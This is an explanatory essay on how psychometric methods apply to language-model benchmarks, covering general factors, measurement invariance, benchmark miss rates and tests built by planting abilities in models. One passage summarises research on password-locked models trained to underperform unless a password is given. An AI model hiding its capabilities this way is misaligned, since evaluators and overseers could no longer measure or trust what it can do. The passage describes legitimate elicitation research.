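HellaSwag asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. It and a set of elementary mathematics problems were both supposed to measure fluid reasoning, but their scores correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which had been classed as a reading test. These models may have no separate ability for fluid reasoning, or HellaSwag may not measure it. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had classed HellaSwag as a test of domain knowledge, but in their analysis it grouped with comprehension.

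Several features of the study may also have strengthened the general factor. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. Many shared models are variants of a few originals, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions on which models with higher overall scores did no better than the rest. This is normal practice when building human tests, because such questions are often faulty. But it makes blind spots harder to find, since a question that weak models answer better than strong ones might reveal an unusual ability.

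Newer studies have found similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, though it did not fully explain the correlations between benchmarks. MMLU and GSM8K scores, for instance, were more strongly correlated than the factor predicted, probably because MMLU includes mathematics and science questions.

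| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by a general factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by a general factor |

These percentages come from different methods and tests, so they are not directly comparable. Together, though, they show that models that do well on one standard benchmark usually do well on others.

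Haznitrama and colleagues also found a possible exception. They gave ten recent models three tests adapted from clinical psychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Scores on the matrices presented as images correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2.

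Chollet's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The second correlation comes from six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. The first correlation's interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68, even if all ten models contributed to it. The models also did worse with images than with text, so the matrices may have measured how well each model reads a picture. If the result holds in a larger sample, the average of the standard benchmarks is a poor guide to at least one kind of reasoning.

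### Later models are better at everything

Among children aged four to fourteen, reading, arithmetic and shoe size all correlate because all three increase with age. Language models' benchmark scores can correlate for a similar reason, since newer models tend to score higher. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examines this problem in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using models released between 2019 and 2025. Across five benchmarks, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the differences in score.

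To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer calculated how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its date, and repeated the analysis with those differences. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so progress inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it. Models that did well for their date on one benchmark still tended to do well for their date on the others.

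He also looked at separate periods, using four of the benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, a set of competition mathematics problems and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign of specialisation. In 2023 most developers were building larger models of the same general design. Later, some concentrated on step-by-step reasoning and others on tools or code. If he is right, correlations from older models overstate how much we can learn about new ones from a standard set of benchmarks.

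He warns that the samples are small and that the last figure is only descriptive. To see what chance alone would produce, he shuffled the scores to remove any real relationship between benchmarks and recalculated the first component 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance produces even higher figures with four models, so the last period provides no evidence that a general factor exists or has weakened.

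The drop between the middle two periods is more interesting. With a fifth benchmark included, the figure falls from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer calls this a real divergence because models released within a few months of one another should show little trend over time. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress had more time to raise the correlations in the earlier one. He tested for a general factor in each period and found one, but he did not test whether the two periods differed by more than chance. Scores close to the maximum could also lower the correlations, because they vary little between models.

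He also claims that models trade one ability for another, for example that knowledge comes at the expense of code. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, the ten leftover correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the negative average is a by-product of the calculation. The five loadings were almost equal, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. If one is above zero, the others must be below it on balance. For five benchmarks with equally variable leftovers, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4.

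The positive exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions remained correlated at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Neither pair matches a CHC ability very well, and both estimates come from 19 models.

### Making the data fit a theory

A good fit between scores and a theory is weaker evidence for the theory if the method could have made almost any theory fit. When a factor analysis has two or more factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. The analyst has to choose one set, and some methods use the theory to guide that choice.

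The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed that intelligence consists of 120 separate abilities. He specified which tests should load on which ability, then rotated the factors to match this target as closely as possible, a technique called Procrustes rotation. In 1973, John Horn, whose work later became part of CHC theory, and his colleague Knapp applied the technique to Guilford's data using randomly generated targets. They found about as much support for these arbitrary theories as for Guilford's.

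An evaluator can guard against this by stating a prediction in advance and testing it with a method that can reject it. Ilić and Gignac did so with their four CHC abilities, and the prediction failed. The structure they accepted is less secure because they chose it after trying others and, after looking at the correlations, allowed three pairs of tests to be related beyond what the abilities in the structure explained. They got similar results with two larger samples, but all three samples came from the same pool of 2,415 models, so a new set of models would be a much better test.

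### Do tests measure people and models in the same way?

Even if language models had the same factors as people, equal scores might not mean equal ability. Psychologists meet this problem when they translate a test or use it in another country, and they check for measurement invariance. *Position* gives the standard definition, from the statistician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

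Here X is the test score, ξ is the quality the test should measure, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the probability distribution of scores. Once we know how much of the quality someone has, knowing their group should not help us predict their score.

Researchers usually check this with an equation for each item:

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

The loading λ_i shows how strongly the quality affects the answer, α_i is the score expected at an average level of the quality, and ε_i is chance. If the loadings differ between people and models, the item measures the quality better in one group than in the other. If only α_i differs, one group gets lower scores at the same level of ability, which can hide a capability. For example, a test of handwritten sums would underestimate the arithmetic of a model that is excellent at arithmetic but bad at reading handwriting.

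Some of the clearest tests of invariance concern personality. *Position* examines a questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the differences in their answers. Among 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random variation in one model's answers. But it does show that we can't assume the item works the same way for GPT-4.

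Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around the behaviour of language models instead of human personality traits. He wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five consistent factors. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves at an average of only 0.09.

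Neither result is conclusive about ability, because a model can describe itself badly and still solve equations, and a mathematics problem has a correct answer whoever solves it. But Contreras's findings are a warning for ability research, because they show that scores can form neat, repeatable factors without predicting behaviour outside the test.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about ability. In one of their tests, the player must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Both people and models could see their past moves, so they didn't have to remember them. People scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. The researchers think models struggle to work with information they already have. But GPT-5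 may have misread the image, in which case the lower score underestimated its ability to keep track of the boxes.

They also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight models showed no similarity or the opposite pattern. This suggests that the tests are not invariant, but a formal check would require a common set of loadings for people and models, and 11 human participants are far too few to estimate them. Ilić and Gignac had no human participants, so the strong general factor they found can't be used to check invariance either.

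Researchers running a larger study would still have to decide what counts as a population of language models. *Position* asks whether to treat each model as one individual or as a population of possible answers. This choice can change the loadings, because they describe differences within a particular population.

### A paper that claims total incompatibility

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) goes further than its evidence supports when it argues that CHC theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. If they were, every score based on human abilities would be meaningless for AI.

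Reddy gave models questions on four CHC abilities and marked the answers in two ways. One method accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, and the other used a language model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175. Reddy attributes this to measuring machines with a human theory, but both methods marked the same answers, so their disagreement is a problem with the marking. Reddy also did not test people, fit a factor model to the four abilities or check measurement invariance.

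The results also contradict one another. The abstract reports that exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions was close to zero, and also that it was 100% for every model. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer is marked wrong because it is a full sentence about Paris instead of the single word. If exact matching rejected such answers, eight models could hardly all have scored 100%. A fault in the scoring software is a more likely explanation than a deep difference between minds.

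Reddy calculates that the odds of eight perfect scores are about 1 in 10¹²⁰ and calls the result impossible. That calculation assumes that the models guessed every answer at random, with a 50% chance of being right.

The conversion to IQ is no more reliable. Claude 3 Opus received an IQ of 85 and GPT-4 received 99, although the judge gave Claude higher marks on all four abilities. Reddy also reports that the problem is worse for models with a higher IQ, using an index that multiplies the gap between the two kinds of marks by the IQ.

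On reading and writing, GPT-5 scored 76% when marked by the judge and 10% when marked by exact matching. The judge may have been too lenient, but much of this gap probably comes from correct answers in the wrong format. An evaluator can fix that formatting problem by changing how answers are marked, without giving up CHC.

### What a general factor says about an untested ability

Suppose a model gets an average score on a set of benchmarks. How likely is it to be unusually good at something the benchmarks leave out? If the untested ability correlates with the overall score at ρ, and both follow a normal distribution, then among models with an average score the ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that such a model is at least one standard deviation above average on the untested ability is

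P = 1 − Φ(1 / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.6, so the model would have to be 1.67 of these smaller standard deviations above the average. The chance of that is about 5%.

An evaluator usually has more than one untested ability to worry about. The last column shows the chance that the model is this good at one or more of 20 untested abilities, assuming the parts of those abilities that the overall score doesn't predict are independent.

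| Correlation with the overall score | Chance for one ability | Chance for at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.6% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.07% | 1.4% |

A correlation of 0.8, about the average loading that Ilić and Gignac found, is fairly reassuring about any single ability, but an average model would still more likely than not stand out in at least one of 20 abilities. A correlation of 0.95 is much more reassuring. One standard deviation is a large difference in their data, about 20 percentage points on a typical test where the average model scored 49%.

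The calculation requires scores to be at least roughly normally distributed. Many of the scores in Ilić and Gignac's data were not, including those on two history tests, which had much flatter distributions. The chance of an extreme result depends heavily on the distribution's shape, so the 0.07% figure is especially uncertain.

The correlation must also hold for new models. Nobody can deliberately raise one of a person's abilities by a large amount and leave the rest unchanged, but a developer can do roughly that by training a model on chemistry or computer security. The correlation found in earlier models may then be badly wrong for the new one.

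The value of ρ is the hardest assumption to defend, because nobody can calculate it for an ability without testing that ability. Evaluators can estimate it from abilities they have tested, but those tests mostly use written questions with short answers, and persuading a stranger or running a long project may be quite different. Even among standard benchmarks, some correlations are far below 0.8. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU correlated at 0.04, although few models had scores on both.

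More analysis of the same scores cannot remove this uncertainty. Suppose Ilić and Gignac's table had a thirteenth column for an ability nobody tested. The other 12 columns would contain the same numbers whether scores on that ability closely followed the general factor or were unrelated to it. Their 66 correlations would therefore be the same, as would the general factor and whatever it leaves unexplained. An ability can affect the correlations only if existing items draw on it, and usually at least two benchmarks must draw on it before an analyst can distinguish its effect from chance.

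In a small example, Krakauer measured how much the general factor changed direction, meaning how much the relative weights of the benchmarks shifted, as he added each new model. With four benchmarks, no model turned it by more than 0.57 degrees. When he included a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. The model had an unusual profile that barely showed up in the first four benchmarks.

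## Testing a benchmark against abilities known to exist

An evaluator needs more than scores to measure how often a benchmark misses an ability. They can give the benchmark to people, animals or AI systems that have demonstrated the ability in some other way, and count how many it identifies. Psychologists have made similar comparisons for decades, and found that some widely used selection tests missed more than half of the people who had the ability.

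### Counting hits and misses

In 1921, the American psychologist Lewis Terman began a search for exceptionally bright children. It missed William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. This was probably because Terman's intelligence test was mainly verbal, whereas both men worked in areas that rely heavily on spatial ability, the ability to picture shapes and mentally rotate or combine them. Two cases are not enough to estimate how often the search missed children with strong spatial ability. We would also need to know how many such children there were and how many of them Terman found.

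Sensitivity is the share of those with an ability whom a test correctly flags:

sensitivity = number flagged who have the ability / number who have the ability

Suppose 40 AI systems can conduct a long negotiation, and a benchmark identifies 28 of them as able to. Its sensitivity to that ability is 70%, and its miss rate is 30%. The evaluator has to determine independently which systems can negotiate, because otherwise the 12 misses would go uncounted. The evaluator also needs some systems that cannot negotiate, because a benchmark that flagged every system would have a sensitivity of 100% without distinguishing those that can negotiate from those that can't.

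A benchmark's measured sensitivity depends on the evaluator's pass mark and on the instructions and tools the test-takers receive. It is also specific to each ability, so a benchmark can be highly sensitive to planning but insensitive to persuasion.

### Spatial talent in American schools

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009) analysed data on about 400,000 American high school students whom researchers had tested and then followed for at least 11 years. A programme that admitted students in the top 1% for either mathematical or verbal ability would have missed 70% of those in the top 1% for spatial ability.

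If the three abilities were unrelated, the programme would have found only about 2% of these students, by chance. Because the abilities are correlated, it found 30%. Even a strong correlation helps little at the extremes. If a single test correlates with spatial ability at 0.8, and both follow a normal distribution, the top 1% on the test will include only about 37% of the top 1% in spatial ability.

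The same correlation makes it unlikely that a model with average benchmark scores is unusually good at a given untested ability, but that is partly because unusual ability is rare. Sensitivity is the share of systems with the ability that the benchmark detects, and it can still be below half.

Talent searches give younger pupils the SAT, a university admission test. Using the normal distribution, Webb, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) estimated in *Spatial Ability* that these searches miss more than half of the top 1% in spatial ability.

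The pupils' later degrees suggest that the spatial tests had measured a real ability. Among students in the top 1% for spatial ability but not for mathematics or verbal ability, just over 15% of the men earned a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as their highest degree, compared with about 5% of men in the whole sample. Those students were probably above average in mathematics too, so spatial ability may not explain the whole difference.

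A second group of students provides a better check. According to Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013), David Lubinski and colleagues followed up 563 people who had scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT at age 13. Mathematical and verbal scores predicted publications and patents 30 years later, and spatial scores improved the prediction. The researchers compared people who held patents with people who had published in each of three broad fields. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation between the groups, and spatial scores for another 7.5%. Only 160 people fell into these groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

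Talent searches miss these students because they have no questions on spatial ability, so marking the mathematical and verbal questions more carefully would not have helped. But psychologists already knew about spatial ability, and CHC theory includes visual processing, so the fault lay in how schools and talent searches applied the theory. Spatial ability is also hard to distinguish from fluid reasoning, according to the National Academies, mainly because most tests of fluid reasoning use visual material.

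### Sums at the market stall

The form of a test can also hide the ability it is meant to measure. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) describes a study of five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked the children to work out prices and change. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test with the same kinds of numbers and operations.

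The children answered 98.2% of 63 questions correctly at the stall. On the formal test, they solved 73.7% of the word problems but only 36.8% of the sums without context. At the stall they usually multiplied by repeated addition. One vendor priced ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting with three for 105, adding more threes to reach 315, and adding one more. On paper the children tried to follow school procedures and often mixed up the rules for addition and multiplication.

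The formal test always came second because the researchers based its questions on the sales. That order gave the children a little practice before the formal test, so it is unlikely to explain the drop. However, five children are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the researchers chose them from children who were already selling things.

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) describes a much larger study of 1,436 children who worked in markets in India. Undercover researchers bought awkward quantities so that the children could not rely on memorised prices. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to calculate the bill of 37 rupees and give the right change.

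The researchers then gave the children a standard Indian school test. In Delhi they also used a pretend market to test schoolchildren of the same ages who had no experience of selling.

| Task | Working children, Kolkata | Working children, Delhi | Other schoolchildren, Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sales, correct by the second try | 95–98% | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| School subtraction | 54% | 51% | 76% |
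| School division | 32% | 15% | 56% |

Subtraction is a fairer comparison than division, since the sales mostly required multiplication, addition and subtraction. Giving change requires subtraction, and nearly all the working children did it correctly. If we treat the sales as proof that a child can subtract, the school subtraction test identified a little over half of the children who could subtract in each city.

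Banerjee and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Only 3% of the Kolkata children could solve a division problem read aloud to them, so writing was not the main obstacle. In Delhi, 2% of the children received help during the sales, and only one child used a calculator. They also paid a random selection of the Delhi children for correct answers and found no evidence that the money made a difference.

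But the children's skill was partly tied to their work. In Delhi, 96% could price goods they sold at the usual price, and 88% could at a different price. With two goods sold in unfamiliar units, the figure fell to 61%. Someone who defines the ability as "running a stall" will conclude that the school test missed it almost half the time, while someone who defines it as "arithmetic in any form" can reply that many of these children didn't fully have it.

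The other schoolchildren did better than the working children on the school test but worse in the pretend market, even with pen, paper and unlimited time. Only 1% of them could answer one practical market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. An evaluator who replaced the school test with the market would therefore miss abilities that the school test detects. A battery needs both kinds of task if its users want to draw conclusions about both kinds of ability.

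### Elephants, dogs and mirrors

Researchers who study animals face a harder version of this problem because they cannot ask the animals what they know. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and touches the mark, many researchers take this as evidence that it recognises itself.

In 1989, Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants showed no sign of recognising themselves in a mirror, although they could use one to find hidden food. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tested three other Asian elephants with a much larger mirror, about 2.5 metres square, that the animals could approach and touch. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a visible mark on her head and ignored an invisible control mark.

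The earlier mirror may have been too small, as people often conclude, but the later experiment also changed the animals and their access to the mirror, so it does not show which change mattered. The other two elephants in that experiment did not touch their marks. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself and still have no motivation to remove a mark. This is plausible for elephants, which regularly cover themselves in dust.

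Dogs generally fail the mirror test, but they rely on smell far more than people do. In 2017, Alexandra Horowitz gave dogs containers of various scents, including their own urine and their own urine with another scent added. The dogs sniffed the altered urine for longer, which Horowitz interpreted as a sign that they recognised the scent as theirs and noticed the change. Critics of smell-based tests reply that a dog may just find an unusual mixture interesting, and that sniffing for longer is weaker evidence of self-recognition than touching a mark on one's own body.

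Neither case gives a sensitivity figure, because no independent evidence establishes how many elephants or dogs recognise themselves. The Brazilian vendors were seen doing the sums before they failed them on paper, but with animals the disputed test is often the only evidence of the ability. The experiments still show that changing the apparatus can change the result, which is a reason to distrust a failure under one set of conditions.

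### Two errors in judging language models

Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models. They distinguish performance, how well a model does on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to do well under ideal conditions. They also describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, which is judging machines by human standards without good reason.

One of these errors, called auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, even when something in the test situation caused it. The other, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because the model works differently from a person. A school examiner would make a similar error by refusing to count the coconut seller's repeated addition as arithmetic because the child had not multiplied in the usual way.

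A method unlike the human one can still be a poor method. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has learned a general procedure for addition with one that looks up answers in a huge table. Only the first is competent at addition, because only it can add numbers outside its examples. They therefore tell evaluators to ask how well a method works on new cases, not how closely it resembles the human one.

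#### What can hide a competence

Awkward instructions and answer formats are the most familiar auxiliary factors, as in Hu and Frank's grammar questions. Deciding whether a demand is auxiliary can be difficult. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure counts against the competence if its cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the model's successes, and that the demand is auxiliary if the cause lies elsewhere in the system. The rule is sensible, but evaluators often don't know which parts of a large model produce its successes.

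Too little computation can also hide an ability. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Theoretical work shows that it cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gives the model more computation and lets it use earlier steps to work out later ones.

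The wording of a prompt can substantially change a model's benchmark score. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model answered 17.7% correctly when they asked for the answer directly, and 78.7% when they added the words "Let's think step by step". On the harder school problems in GSM8K, the same change raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The researchers did not retrain the model between the two tests.

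Suppose an evaluator had decided to credit a model with multi-step arithmetic if it solved at least half of the MultiArith problems. The evaluator would have missed the ability by asking only the direct question, but adding one sentence to the prompt would have revealed it. That sentence contained no mathematics, so the model must have supplied the calculations.

Many newer models reason at length without being told to, so the trick is mostly of historical interest. But a tight limit on reasoning can still lower a score, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness and the reasoning effort.

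Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing any steps. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With only a few repetitions it preferred "jars", but with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". A test that allowed only a few repetitions would have recorded a failure, even though the model could answer the question.

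The last factor is interference, where a model has learned a good method but something else in the network disrupts it. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers examined one of these networks during training and found that it had already formed a general method, but memorised answers were still impairing its results on new sums. Its performance improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

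Here the evidence for the ability came from inside the network, so it was independent of the test score. In principle, evaluators could use the same approach to find test-takers with a known ability. This is currently difficult with large models, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that a researcher can find a meaningful pattern inside a network even if the network hardly uses it.

#### Reading too much into success

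Excusing every failure would be a mistake. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports only the best result may have found a lucky prompt. Worked examples can also give away the method, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. Millière and Rathkopf accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons, and conclude that both successes and failures are only provisional evidence.

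Testing people and models under matched conditions, as Burnell and colleagues also recommend, helps with both problems. If they receive equivalent instructions, practice and tools, a failure is harder to attribute to unequal treatment.

To check whether a success reflects the system's own ability, the evaluator gives the same help to a system known to lack that ability. If that system also succeeds, the help probably supplied the answer. The evaluator should also choose prompts using one set of questions and report the score on another, so that a prompt that worked by luck doesn't inflate the score.

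Testing people and models under equal conditions can require presenting the same task differently to each. A puzzle on a printed sheet suits a person, but a model that reads images badly may need the same information as text. The evaluator has to decide which differences only remove an obstacle and which make the task itself easier, and should publish the results under each condition so that readers can disagree with those decisions.

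Some people object that human ability is the only suitable standard, because human thought is the only clear example we have of reasoning with language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers must start with human abilities, but they want those abilities to guide the search, not to serve as conditions a machine must meet. They expect that research on how models work may eventually produce a new list of abilities that describes machines better.

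### Planting an ability on purpose

With language models, evaluators have an option that psychologists never had. They can train an ability into a model, so that they know which model has it, and then see whether a benchmark detects the difference. A planted-ability test of a theory-built battery could work as follows:

1. A team that did not design the battery chooses an ability outside its theory, such as guessing a writer's native language from their English.
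2. The team makes two copies of a model. It trains one on the ability and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material of a similar kind.
3. It confirms with a direct test that only the first copy has the ability, and checks that their other skills remain similar.
4. Testers who do not know what the team planted, or in which copy, run the battery on both.
5. The testers report any difference that exceeds a limit set in advance, and the team counts the correct detections.

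The second copy is important because any extra training can change a model. Without the second copy, a battery that detected only the effects of recent training might appear to have found the ability.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the battery reports a difference that does not exist. The team can include sham pairs, in which neither copy has a planted ability. False alarms accumulate quickly in a battery with many parts. If each of ten independent scores has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

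1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

so the limit for each score has to be stricter.

Testers should be allowed to answer "no difference". If they must always choose one copy, they will guess correctly in about half the pairs where they can't detect a difference. Suppose they choose correctly in 24 of 30 pairs. If the battery detects a share d of the abilities and the testers guess on the rest, they should be right in about d + (1 − d)/2 of the pairs. Setting this to 0.8 gives d = 0.6, so the battery detected about 18 of the 30 abilities, and the testers guessed correctly on about six of the other 12.

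A narrow benchmark, such as a set of coloured-grid puzzles, would probably give almost the same score to a model that can identify a writer's native language and a model that cannot. The test would be more informative for a broad battery like the CHC-based AGI score, where the result is harder to predict because some tasks might draw on the planted ability in ways the designers did not expect.

Safety researchers have used planted abilities for a related purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden performance without the password. Their experiment tests elicitation when the evaluator already knows which ability to look for, so it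 does not measure how often a fixed set of tests would detect an ability that its designers had left out.

### Thirty detections out of thirty

Even a perfect result leaves room for misses. If a battery misses a share m of all abilities, and the planted ones are a random sample, the probability that it detects all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, a run of 30 detections would happen by luck about 4% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

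(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

An evaluator who plants 30 abilities and finds all of them can say with 95% confidence that the battery misses at most about 10% of such abilities. Whenever all the planted abilities are found, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number planted.

| Abilities planted | Abilities missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
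|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

One miss in 30 pairs raises the limit from about 10% to 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 pairs of models with no misses. If the testers had to choose one copy in every pair, 30 correct choices would give a limit of about 19% instead of 10%, because about half of any misses would be hidden by correct guesses.

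The formula also assumes that the abilities are independent. Thirty obscure programming languages would count as 30 abilities, but a battery that detected one would probably detect the rest. If the 30 abilities form six groups that the battery either detects or misses as a whole, the evaluator has only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 39%.

Random sampling is harder still, because nobody has a complete list of possible abilities to draw from. A team can vary the subject, the length of the task and the tools involved, and can include abilities from real incidents. The miss rate it measures will still apply only to the kinds of abilities it thought to plant. The acceptable miss rate depends on the decision that relies on it.

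### Planted and natural abilities

A planted ability may be easier to detect than one that develops during a model's ordinary training. The team will probably train the model until it performs well, since a weak ability would make the experiment hard to interpret. A natural ability might be inconsistent, or appear only when the model has the right tools and several hours to work.

Narrow training also has side effects. A model trained on thousands of essays by language learners may start to write differently or get better at spotting grammatical mistakes, and the battery could detect those changes instead of the intended ability. Training the second copy on similar material reduces this problem, but a closer match increases the risk that the second copy also learns some of the ability.

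Testers who know they are in such an experiment will look hard for small differences between two nearly identical models. In ordinary use, they have no untrained copy to compare the model with. A difference of two percentage points might be obvious between the two copies but go unnoticed among models from different developers.

Natural abilities may be easier to detect than planted ones in one respect, because they often improve along with a model's general ability. Planting is meant to raise one ability and leave the others unchanged. Selecting students by their mathematical and verbal scores identified 30% of the most spatially talented because the abilities were correlated, and a planted-ability test removes most of that correlation. A low detection rate could therefore exaggerate how often a battery misses abilities that normally develop together. It would be a fairer estimate of how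 often the battery misses abilities when a developer trains a model intensively in one field.

Evaluators can reduce these uncertainties by planting each ability at several strengths and by adding models with natural abilities that other tests have confirmed. If a battery detects a planted ability only at full strength, or detects planted abilities much more often than natural ones, its overall detection rate overstates how well it detects abilities.

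## Searching for abilities that no theory has named

Planting an ability tests a benchmark only against abilities that someone has already thought of. Users and researchers have come across things language models can do that no intelligence test had covered, such as naming the author of an unpublished draft. An evaluator can search for more of these abilities deliberately, for example by having one model write tests for another, and can use the results to estimate how much the search has missed. That estimate helps the evaluator decide whether to keep searching, but it leaves out any ability the search could not reach.

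### Abilities noticed outside the tests

GPT-4 inferred that someone lived in Melbourne from an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

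A model's answer counted as "right" if it matched the label that the researchers had assigned by hand after reading the profile. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases, while the models had only the comments. A correct answer was marked wrong if the labeller had made a mistake, so the study could not show that models were more accurate than people. The models were 240 times faster, taking about 28 minutes for labelling that took the researchers about 112 hours.

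*SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech, traces the task to competitions in 2013 where programs guessed a writer's age and gender. Computational linguists therefore had a name for the ability long before anyone tested chatbots for it, although it had no name in theories of intelligence.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) reported 86.7% on SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people. This figure can't be compared with the 85% from 2023, because the profiles are different and artificial. Invented profiles have the advantage that the correct answers don't depend on a human reader's guess. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that, in a test with synthetic posts and images, Google's Gemini scored 92 for inferring people's occupations and human participants scored 55. Synthetic posts may contain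 clearer clues than real ones, so the gap could be smaller on real profiles.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had a private test of whether new models could recognise an author, in which she pasted in her own unpublished writing and asked who wrote it. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes her as saying that models usually gave flattering wrong answers. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft political column. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) says it also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She got the same answer for the column through the developer interface, and a friend got it on his own computer, so the model probably wasn't using her account details.

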